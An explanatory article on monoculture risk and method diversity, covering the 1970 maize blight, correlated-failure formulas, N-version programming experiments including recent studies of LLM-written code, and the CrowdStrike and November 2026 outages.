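# Method diversity and monoculture risk in military and civilian systems that depend on AI

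## What monoculture and method diversity mean

In a monoculture, many systems depend on the same component, so one flaw in it can affect them all. One remedy is method diversity, which means using different methods for the same function so that they are less likely to fail on the same cases. A method here is the basic way a system reaches its output, such as a trained neural network, hand-written rules, a physical model or a formal proof checker. Both ideas now matter to armed forces and to operators of critical infrastructure, meaning power, water, transport, finance, communications and other systems whose failure would seriously harm a country. The word monoculture comes from farming, and the 1970 US maize blight shows how the danger arises.

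Nearly all American maize by then grew from hybrid seed, which companies produce by crossing two inbred lines. The mother plants must not pollinate themselves, so at first workers pulled off their pollen-bearing tassels by hand. Breeders later found it cheaper to make the mother plants' pollen sterile, using a trait from a Texas variety called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. American breeders did not recognise that the gene responsible, which lies outside the cell nucleus, also made the plants highly susceptible to one new race of a leaf fungus.

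Doyle (1985), in *Altered Harvest*, says at least 80 per cent of hybrid maize had the trait in 1970, while Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the share above 85 per cent. Both put the loss at 15 per cent of the national crop, worth about $1 billion at the time. Some southern states lost more than half of their crop. The scientific investigation was the National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972), a study for the National Academy of Sciences. It says, in a passage Doyle quotes, that America's maize plants had become "as alike as identical twins".

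A farmer choosing seed could not see this, and one who bought from two companies to spread the risk more often than not got seed with the same weakness from both. In 1979 the activist Pat Mooney complained that the many brand names had "disguised" the sameness underneath (quoted in Curry 2022, *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography*). *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity*, a National Academies review from about two decades after the blight, warns against counting varieties because companies may sell very similar plants under different names.

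Testing had also missed the problem. Philippine breeders reported in 1962 and 1965 that the fungus was severely damaging some of their lines with Texas cytoplasm. The Illinois plant pathologist A. L. Hooker tested the same lines in 1963, with and without the trait, and found no difference. According to Doyle, this was because the tests did not include the new race of the fungus. A test of a shared component can rule out only the faults that the test would trigger.

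How much blame the breeders deserve is still in dispute. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, which estimates the loss at about 16 per cent, treats the episode as an unlucky consequence of a useful advance and notes that the epidemic lasted only one year. Pataky, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, adds that two years later the average yield was 10 per cent higher than ever before. The recovery was quick partly because seed companies went back to pulling tassels. This was a fallback, a second way of performing a function that takes over when the first fails or is withdrawn. Even so, Doyle reports that new resistant seed covered only about 23 per cent of the crop in the spring of 1971, and according to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, new hybrids went to the fields that year without the usual lengthy testing.

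### Five levels of monoculture

In 1970, maize was sold under many brands that shared one cytoplasm. AI systems can likewise differ in one respect and be the same in another, so it helps to distinguish five levels: supplier, model, training data, method, and hardware or platform.

A supplier monoculture exists when many users depend on one company. If an air force buys its maintenance planning, translation and intelligence summaries from one firm, a contract dispute or bankruptcy could take away all three at once, even if nothing is wrong with the software. A hospital group that rents its scheduling and dictation tools from one vendor faces the same risk.

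Products from different companies may still run on the same model. Two command staffs could use planning assistants from rival contractors and get the same bad advice, because both assistants pass the question to the same large language model (a neural network trained on very large amounts of text and often images and code to produce text and carry out tasks). Shared models are already common in civilian systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education.

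Separate teams can build models with the same gaps if they train them on the same data. If two firms train vehicle-recognition software for drones on one archive of aerial photographs, and the archive has no tanks under snow, both products may miss tanks in winter. Two banks that train credit models on the same bureau's records will tend to misjudge the same applicants. Researchers call the general idea the component-sharing hypothesis. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) presents it as the claim that the same people are more likely to be rejected everywhere when organisations adopt the same underlying model, or models trained on the same data.

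Sameness of method is harder to spot, since the makers, the models and the data may all differ. Two neural networks still work in the same basic way and may share its weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews evidence from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Examples designed against one model also defeat others, to the extent that the models share structure. A warship that relied on two neural networks to tell missiles from decoys would be exposed to such an attack. Pairing one network with a physical model of flight paths would give an attacker two different problems to solve. A power company that forecasts demand with two neural networks similarly risks having both fail in a heatwave hotter than any in either network's training data.

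The last level is the underlying hardware or platform, such as chips, operating systems, cloud services or satellite signals. Drones with unrelated software will all lose their way if they navigate by the same satellite signal and an enemy jams it. Competing payment apps will stop together if they run in the same data centre and it loses power.

Diversity at one level does not ensure diversity at the others. Supplier diversity, or buying from several companies, protects against a bankruptcy but not against a flaw in the model if the companies all license the same one. Conversely, a single company could sell a neural network together with a rule-based checker, which gives the buyer two methods from one supplier. Bengio and colleagues describe a further problem they call model convergence. Separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways, so a list of different models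 may overstate their variety. Nuclear systems have faced this problem for much longer, and their regulators use a formal list of types of diversity.

More variety does not always protect against a shared failure. The American chestnut was a genetically varied species, but a fungus virtually destroyed it because the trees shared a susceptibility to it. The National Academies call such cases unusual, but they show that a planner has to ask whether two systems share the particular weakness that a given event would exploit, even if the systems differ in many other ways.

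### Redundancy and common-cause failure

Engineers have long guarded against failure with redundancy, which means having more than one component, identical or different, for the same function. A pumping station with two pumps keeps running when a bearing wears out in one of them. This works because two unlikely, unrelated failures seldom happen at once. But a flood in the basement could disable both pumps, and adding a third identical pump there would not help. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail because of one shared fault or event.

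AI systems can share many points of failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers groups of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, when all the agents run on the same language model. A single unusual or hostile input can make every agent fail at once. Worse, the agents then agree with one another, and an observer may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

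How much protection does a second system give? The answer depends on how strongly the failures go together, and a short formula makes this exact. Take two systems that each fail on a share p of cases. Let r be the correlation between their failures: 0 if they fail independently, 1 if they always fail together. Then

P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1−p)

The term p² is the rate at which both systems would fail if their errors were independent. The second term is the increase due to correlated errors, which fall on the same cases more often than independent errors would. It equals the correlation times p(1−p), the variance of a single yes-or-no failure. The sum is the pair's co-failure rate, the share of cases on which every system in a group is wrong.

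Suppose two systems each fail in one of every hundred cases, so p = 0.01. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or one in ten thousand. If their failures have a correlation of r = 0.3, the probability that both fail rises by 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00297 to about 0.0031, which is about 31 times as high.

| Correlation r | Both fail | Compared with independence | Chance that the second fails, given that the first has |
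|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 times | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11 times | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.0031 | 31 times | 31% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 times | 100% |

A correlation of only 0.01 doubles the rate of joint failure compared with independence. At r = 0.3 the second system is still worth having, since it cuts total failures to about a third of what one system alone would suffer, but a planner who assumed independence would expect a hundredfold cut. The bottom row shows two copies of one model, which always fail together, so the second copy adds cost without reducing failures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits the economists' version of this point to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who argued in 2021 that when institutions all use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them.

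Making the components better does not remove the problem. If each system improves tenfold, to p = 0.001, and r stays at 0.3, the joint failure rate falls to about 0.0003. With independent failures it would be 0.000001, so the actual rate is now about 300 times the independent rate, up from 31 times. It is also hard to measure r. A large test can distinguish r = 0.3 from independence, since 10,000 cases at p = 0.01 should produce about 31 joint failures if r = 0.3 and one if failures are independent. But the result holds only for the kinds of case tested, and Hooker's maize trials, for example, had left out the fungus that mattered.

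### The worry about AI and the case for one good system

Bengio and colleagues worry about single points of failure. When many applications use the same model, a fault in it can spread to all of them, so a single vulnerability can cause harm in several sectors at once. Developers and regulators struggle to keep track of everything a given model supports, which makes thorough testing before release very difficult. Fixing the model after release disrupts the applications that rely on it. The passage describes a mechanism but gives no example of a disaster it has caused, so it is more a reason to look for evidence than evidence itself.

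Monoculture can weaken defence in depth, which means layering independent safeguards so that if one fails, others still hold. Safeguards that run on the same model as the system they guard lose much of that independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* applies this to software, arguing that when similar models write, defend and test a program, some defects may be hard for any of them to find.

One can reasonably argue against diversity on the grounds that one well-tested system may be safer than several weaker ones, and that variety takes money and skill. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a quick analogy with agriculture is not enough to show that using one algorithm everywhere is bad. It questions, for instance, whether the practice makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere they apply. The paper concerns decisions about people, such as hiring, so its argument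 applies only partly to air defence or power grids. The maize growers also had good reasons for uniformity. According to the National Academies, it brought substantial gains in the size and quality of the harvest. Only 5 per cent of US maize breeders surveyed in 1981 considered genetic vulnerability a major problem, and breeders were confident that they could produce resistant replacements quickly. Relying on replacements makes sense if they exist and users can survive until they arrive.

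The cost of variety differs from case to case. The average price of hybrid maize seed rose from $13.70 a bushel in 1969 to $25 in 1974. Doyle attributes the rise to the difficulty of producing resistant seed, though general inflation must have played some part. Oats were a more favourable case. Browning (1974), in *Diversity*, reports that Iowa farmers were growing mixtures of oat lines with different resistance genes on over half a million acres a year, and that the mixtures held back the crop's main disease. With AI, a second method needs its own specialists, data and tests, so an organisation with a fixed budget may end up with two mediocre systems instead of one good one.

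The formula shows when that trade is a bad one. Suppose one option is a single system that fails once in a thousand cases, and the other is a pair of systems that each fail once in a hundred. If the pair fail independently, they fail together only once in ten thousand cases. At r = 0.3, they fail together about three times as often as the single system fails alone. The pair has the lower failure rate only if the correlation is below roughly 0.09. Even this overstates the pair's reliability, because it assumes that whenever exactly one of them is wrong, someone can tell which. At r = 0.3, exactly one is wrong in about 1.4 per cent of cases.

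Running the same system at many sites, however, creates a risk that the failure rate at any one site does not show. If a hundred hospitals run the same excellent system, a flaw in it can affect all of them on the same morning, leaving no neighbouring hospital able to take the patients. A planner choosing between one system and several therefore needs a figure for r, and cannot get it by assuming that separate teams make separate mistakes. An experiment with 27 independently written programs tested that assumption.

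## Independently written programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, without talking to each other, to guard against bugs. Their programs, called versions, run side by side on the same inputs, and software called a voter compares the outputs and uses the majority's answer. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and L. Chen proposed the technique in the 1970s as a software counterpart to hardware redundancy.

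If three versions of a program each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Some advocates concluded that the individual versions did not need to be very reliable and that developers could save on testing. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports one suggestion to buy software by mail order from hobbyist programmers. By 1986, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on the wings of its A310. Swedish State Railways was using two for signalling around Gothenburg, where any disagreement between them turned the signals red.

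### The experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson suspected that people working separately tend to make the same mistakes. To test this, they asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write the software for a simple anti-missile system, a task originally from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points representing radar echoes and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then uses the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students in Virginia and eighteen in California each wrote a version and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

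Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers used a different 200 for each one, so that the tests would not remove the same bugs from every version. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed a case if it crashed or got any of 241 intermediate and final results wrong. Each case represented an unusual event on the radar. If such events occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would take about twenty years of operation.

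Individually, the versions were very good. Six never failed, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent. The average version failed about 700 times in the million. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126. The gap was 100.51 standard deviations, a measure of how much a count varies by chance, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

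Failures shared by three or more versions exceeded chance by an even wider margin. They occurred on 704 of the million cases, and on two of those, eight versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, three or more would be expected to fail together on less than one case in the million.

Shared teaching does not explain the result, because programs from different universities failed on the same cases. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them too. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

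Some of the programmers had misunderstood the same thing. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding changed the answer. Another part of the task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at a given point is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson did not think unclear wording in the specification caused either mistake. About half of the faults they found affected two or more versions.

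The programs were short, student-written solutions to a single problem, so the exact figures may not carry over to other software. But experience did not obviously help. The programmer who knew most about real-time systems, and had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a version with several faults that also appeared in other versions.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Two NASA researchers, Eckhardt and Lee, had already worked out a mathematical explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), which allowed for the fact that some inputs could be harder than others. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of a computer-controlled aircraft. Any team will find it harder to program the aircraft correctly for landing in severe wind shear than for level flight in perfect conditions.

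For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write for the task that would fail on x. Now pick two of these programs at random. On a given input, each fails with probability θ(x), and both fail with probability θ(x)², so on that one input their failures are independent. But a system in use meets many inputs of varying difficulty. Its co-failure rate is therefore the average of θ² over all of them, counting each input by how often it occurs:

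P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the rate at which both programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty varies across inputs, and it is never negative. So two programs chosen this way will on average fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally hard.

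Suppose that 2 per cent of inputs are hard and that 40 per cent of programs would fail on each of them. The other inputs are easy, and only 0.2 per cent of programs would fail on each.

| Inputs | Share of inputs | One program fails | Both programs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2% | 40% | 16% |
| Easy | 98% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |
| All | 100% | about 1% | about 0.32% |

If failures were independent, both programs would fail on about 0.01 per cent of inputs. The true figure is 32 times as high, which corresponds to a correlation r of about 0.3, although neither team copied from the other. This is because when the first program fails, there is an 80 per cent chance that the input was a hard one, which raises the chance that the second also fails from 1 per cent to 32 per cent.

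Voting does not help much in this example. A vote among three such programs would be wrong on about 0.7 per cent of inputs, compared with 1 per cent for a single program and 0.03 per cent for a vote among three that failed independently. If 60 per cent of programs failed on the hard inputs, instead of 40 per cent, the majority would usually be wrong on them, and adding more versions would make a wrong majority more likely. Eckhardt and Lee recognised this possibility but thought it unlikely.

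They also calculated how many versions a system would need to keep failures below one in a billion if each version failed on two in every ten thousand inputs. The independence formula gives five. Their model gives seventeen, using a spread of difficulty that they considered reasonable. They had to assume the spread because nobody had measured one, and this remains a weakness of the model in practice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that estimating θ for a new project would require many separately written programs for the same task.

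### Using deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same general way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They considered what happens if a project makes its teams work differently, for instance by requiring different programming languages or testing procedures. An input may then be hard for a team using method A and easy for a team using method B, so each method has its own difficulty function:

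P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. If the numbers in the example stay the same but the 2 per cent of inputs that are hard for method B are different from the 2 per cent that are hard for method A, each program still fails on about 1 per cent of inputs, but both fail on only 0.0036 per cent. That is about a third of the rate for independent programs and a ninetieth of the rate when the same inputs are hard for both methods.

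This is the main theoretical argument for method diversity. It depends on different inputs being hard for different methods, and a project has to test for that, because using a different language or procedure does not guarantee it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes such a test for software that one AI model writes and another checks. The tester divides the rate at which the checker misses flaws in the writer's code by the rate at which it misses flaws from elsewhere. A ratio above 1 means the writer and checker tend to miss the same flaws, and a ratio below 1 means they do better together than independent systems would.

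### The dispute, and what voting achieved

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly, because its student programmers followed no prescribed development process and the versions received too little testing. They also thought a six-page specification left little room for diversity. Avizienis and Lyu pointed to a UCLA study of six programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

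Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that they had followed Avizienis's own published definition of the technique, and that their versions failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates were available. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed algorithms, which made the programs more alike. Counting identical faults could not settle the question, because many of the coincident failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, but took effect on the same inputs.

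The strongest evidence on their side came from a second large experiment, in which NASA and four universities produced 20 programs from one specification. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reported that these programs did not fail independently either. Kelly, one of the critics, was a member of the group that ran the experiment. No experiment that the critics cited had tested whether failures were independent and found that they were.

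Joseph made a better point about what should count as a failure. If most versions fail but give different wrong answers, the voter can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson counted such cases as failures, reasoning that voting is meant to keep a service running. That is reasonable for a missile interceptor, which has to respond. But a railway can turn its signals red and wait, so a visible disagreement there is much less harmful than an unnoticed wrong answer.

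Voting still reduced failures considerably, even though the versions did not fail independently. In the 27-program experiment, the average single version failed on 0.07 per cent of cases and the average group of three failed on 0.004 per cent, about 17 times less often. In the NASA experiment, the rate fell from 0.6 per cent to 0.02 per cent. The gain would have been far larger if failures had been independent. Based on the failure rates of the 27 versions, groups of three would then have failed about once in a million cases, whereas the real groups failed about 40 times in a million.

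Littlewood and colleagues report that in every controlled experiment they knew of, groups of versions were more reliable, on average, than single versions. They also warn against relying on the average, because an operator depends on the particular group it has bought. In the 1986 data, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions.

The experiments provide much less evidence on whether voting is worth the money. According to Knight and Leveson, only one of the university experiments had tried to compare voting with other uses of the same effort, such as more thorough testing. Aircraft makers came to different conclusions. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important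 way of catching mistakes in the requirements. Both companies did use more than one type of processor.

Testing cannot establish whether separately written programs fail independently in the most critical systems. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that an operator must see about 46,000 demands in a row without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once in ten thousand demands. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's flight controls to be far rarer, at around one in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

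### Programs written by language models

Large language models have removed much of the cost of writing extra versions of a program, so researchers are again asking whether the versions fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. The models wrote in five programming languages and were prompted in three ways: with a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model produced five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompting strategy, or about 200,000 programs in all. The researchers discarded the 41 per cent that failed any of three basic tests, much as a buyer would, and compared the failures of the rest.

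On ordinary inputs, the number of failures that a pair of programs shared exceeded the number expected by chance by an average of 2.04 standard deviations, and the excess was statistically significant for about two thirds of pairs. On edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows, the average rose to 3.39 standard deviations. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this pattern if difficulty varies most among edge cases.

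Failures overlapped most among programs written by the same model. Using different models reduced the overlap, but most combinations were still far from independent. The least correlated pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average correlation of 0.80. Changing the programming language made less difference than changing the model, and changing the prompt made almost none, even when the prompt asked for something unconventional.

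Voting improved reliability only slightly. The researchers counted a program or voting group as reliable on a problem if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Groups of three achieved 43 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and groups of five achieved 44 per cent. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figures were 27 and 24 per cent. No combination of models beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98. The strongest pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97.

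Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that different symptoms often had the same cause. One problem was to find which values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs they examined for it failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw: they relied on overall figures, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. A buyer who looked only at which tests each program failed would have thought these programs more diverse than they were.

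The study left out the largest models, and contest problems are smaller and clearer than most real software. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested stronger models on the original missile task. They gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write, run and correct code. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the agents wrote in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

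More than half of these 48 programs never failed in a million cases. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The main cause was one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents, so using a different language, such as Rust instead of Pascal, did not prevent it.

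Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. Much of the benefit came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. Voting could not remove a mistake that most of a group shared, and some groups still failed on 419 cases. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so a buyer who had picked Codex alone would have done better than the average voting group. But the buyer could not have used the acceptance tests to choose Codex, because all 48 programs had passed them.

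## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update was for Falcon, a product that watches a computer for signs of attack. Organisations tend to install such software on every machine they own, so a fault in it can stop the spare machines along with the ones in use. The update changed detection rules that CrowdStrike's engineers write by hand. Falcon also includes machine-learning models, but they did not cause the outage.

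### How the update crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when the company added a new kind of rule to Falcon to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Each rule compares pieces of information about an event with a set of patterns. CrowdStrike's definitions file listed 21 pieces of information, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20.

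For about five months the mismatch did no harm. The early rules all had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st position, so Falcon never needed to look up the missing value. CrowdStrike's twelve automated test cases had a wildcard there too. Microsoft's certification programme could not have caught the problem either, because it tests each new version of Falcon with the rule files that exist at the time. As in Hooker's maize trials, nobody had tested the condition that later caused the failure, in this case a rule without a wildcard in the 21st position.

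On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a real pattern in the 21st position. A checking program passed them because it worked from the definitions file, which specified 21 values. At the next named-pipe event, Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read past the end of the list, picked up an invalid memory address, and tried to use it. A simple check on the list's length would have prevented this, but CrowdStrike had not included one.

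When an ordinary program reads invalid memory, Windows usually closes only that program. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see and block malicious activity across the whole computer. When code in the kernel makes the same error, Windows shuts everything down. CrowdStrike also loads this code early in start-up, so that it is running before any malware. Many computers therefore crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a corrected file.

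The repair was simple but slow. It meant starting the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and deleting the faulty file. Staff had to do this by hand on each machine unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of its Windows customers' machines to be back online.

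### Why so few computers caused so much harm

The 8.5 million computers were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The outage still halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. Some effects lasted into the following week, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. Alaska state troopers warned that many emergency call centres were not working properly.

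Microsoft attributes the outage's wide impact to the many enterprises that use CrowdStrike and run critical services. It also mattered that the failures were concentrated within organisations. If a fault struck one Windows computer in a hundred at random, a hospital with 5,000 computers would lose about 50, and staff could move to another desk. In July 2024 a hospital that used Falcon throughout could lose most of its computers at once, while one with a different product lost none. A component's share of the world market is therefore a poor measure of the danger. A planner needs to know what share of an organisation's machines a single update can reach, and how many of the hospitals or airlines in a region would receive the same update.

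### The 2003 warning about Microsoft

Security specialists had been arguing about this kind of dependence for two decades. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. LWN's *Monopolies and security* summarises the reasoning as being that when one system is vulnerable, all of them are. *CyberInsecurity* called for an end to the monoculture and suggested, among other things, making Microsoft offer Office on Linux and other operating systems.

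The lobbying group that published the paper, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had Microsoft's competitors Sun and Oracle among its members. Critics pointed this out at the time. It is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. The technology writer Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the monoculture was a danger but found the paper unsatisfactory.

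There are two more substantial objections to mixing platforms. A common platform is cheaper to run, since an organisation needs only one set of specialists and can send the same patch to every machine. An organisation with mixed platforms also has more kinds of flaw to defend against, and an intruder who needs only one way in can pick the weaker platform.

Splitting machines between two platforms makes total failure less likely but partial failure more likely. Suppose each platform has a 5 per cent chance per year of a fault that stops every machine running it, and that the faults are independent. An organisation that uses one platform has a 5 per cent chance of losing all its machines. If it splits them evenly between the two, it has a 9.5 per cent chance of losing half of them and a 0.25 per cent chance of both platforms failing in the same year. The average loss is the same either way,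 so mixing is worthwhile only if half the machines can keep the service going.

The organisation also has to split its machines so that either platform can do every essential job. If an airline runs check-in on one platform and crew scheduling on the other, a fault in either can ground its flights, so it is worse off than with a single platform.

The outage only partly supports Geer and colleagues' 2003 paper. The paper was right about the mechanism, but the dangerous dependence in this case was on a security supplier. More than 99 per cent of Windows computers kept running, so Windows was not the shared component that failed, although its design let another company's code crash it. Machines running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they do not use the faulty file, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms. An airline with Linux on half its computers would have kept that half running.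 It could have protected as many by keeping Windows everywhere and buying a different security product for half the machines, which would probably have been much easier.

The evidence for a common platform is also mixed. Because the affected machines all had the same fault, one set of instructions could repair them, and Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers apply it. But a common platform is easy to patch because a supplier can reach every machine quickly, and the fault spread the same way. The outage was an accident, so it cannot show whether a mixed platform is harder to defend against attackers.

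### Staged rollout as an alternative to diversity

Neither CrowdStrike's analysis nor Microsoft's statement compares the organisations that kept working with those that did not. The clearest protection was having computers that did not run Falcon on Windows. Manual fallbacks helped in some places. At some Indian airports, airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand, which kept passengers moving, but slowly. This works only where staff still know the procedure and have the information they need on paper.

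A staged rollout could have prevented most of the harm without customers needing a second product. In a staged rollout, a supplier sends an update to a small group first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1 per cent of the machines that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down, and their sudden disappearance from the network would have been an obvious warning. But CrowdStrike did not release these rule files in stages, and customers could not choose to delay them.

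The main drawback of releasing updates in stages is delay. CrowdStrike sends out rule files quickly because they protect against new methods of attack, and the customers who receive a file last remain exposed for longest. A supplier can reduce the delay by keeping the stages short, which is enough to catch a fault that crashes computers within minutes but is less effective against faults that take longer to appear.

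CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages and lets customers decide when and where to install them. It also added the missing length check, corrected the number of values, and began testing every new rule before release, having previously fully tested only the first rule of each kind. The company said it would move more of Falcon out of the kernel as Windows made that possible, but that significant work remained. Microsoft announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative in November 2024. It includes a way to send repairs over the network to computers that cannot start, and support for security products that run outside the kernel.

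These changes address the faults of July 2024 quite directly. They would not have prevented either of the two largest outages of November 2026.

### The outages of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed for almost 24 hours. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists police departments, schools, governments and OpenAI among those affected.

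The cause was a defect in an update that Microsoft had installed in July on its gateway servers, which connect users to the service. Under heavy load, the defect made a server's processor cores compete for the same resource until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more cores, but Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026).

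According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), traffic from the Teams messaging service then moved to the email gateways as North American use reached its daily peak, while maintenance had reduced the number of available servers. Microsoft's engineers had designed the system to handle this combination, and it would have done so without the defect. Instead, when one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which had the same defect and also failed. The outage peaked within two hours, with more than 80 per cent of the servers unresponsive. Because the spare servers were identical, sending them the extra traffic spread the failure.

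As in the CrowdStrike outage, testing missed a fault that then disabled many identical machines. But a staged rollout lasting days or weeks would not have revealed this fault, because the July update had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The update's age also made recovery harder, since Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a recent change could not quickly remove it. Keeping some gateways on older software might have preserved part of the service, but those servers would have lacked later fixes.

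The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Its contractor L3Harris, which maintains the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, the devices that direct network traffic. A recent change from copper to fibre-optic cable had made the problem worse. According to NewsTalk 1320 KWHN's *FAA Ground Stop Blamed On Router Incompatibility* (2026), the FAA found that a newly installed device in Arkansas had sent thousands of connection attempts to older equipment, and that a device in Texas had behaved similarly. The volume of messages made the network unstable.

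This is evidence for the view that mixed equipment brings its own faults. It is weaker evidence against diversity as a safeguard, because the old and new routers were parts of one network and neither could take over if the other failed. Two separate networks with different routers would have given the FAA a fallback but cost much more. About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air when the fault struck, and all landed safely.

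Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks as the cause of that week's outages and attributed them to companies patching their software on a much larger scale than before. Deutscher notes that AI models have found thousands of vulnerabilities in recent months, which leaves administrators less time to prepare each fix. That pressure could make suppliers shorten their staged rollouts just when they are sending out more updates. But hurried patching does not explain the FAA's failure well, because the published accounts point to new equipment and cabling.

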